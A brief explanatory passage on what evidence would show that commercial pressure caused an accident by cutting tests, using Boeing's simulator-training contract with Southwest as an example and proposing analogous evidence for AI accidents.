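To show that commercial pressure caused a particular accident by shortening tests, investigators would need evidence that a cancelled test would probably have found the fault, and that people cancelled it because of a competitor, a customer or an investor. Boeing's contract with Southwest is strong evidence of such pressure because it put a price on simulator training years before the crashes. For an AI accident, similar evidence might be a sales contract with a penalty for late delivery, or a revised test plan dated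 the day after a rival's launch.
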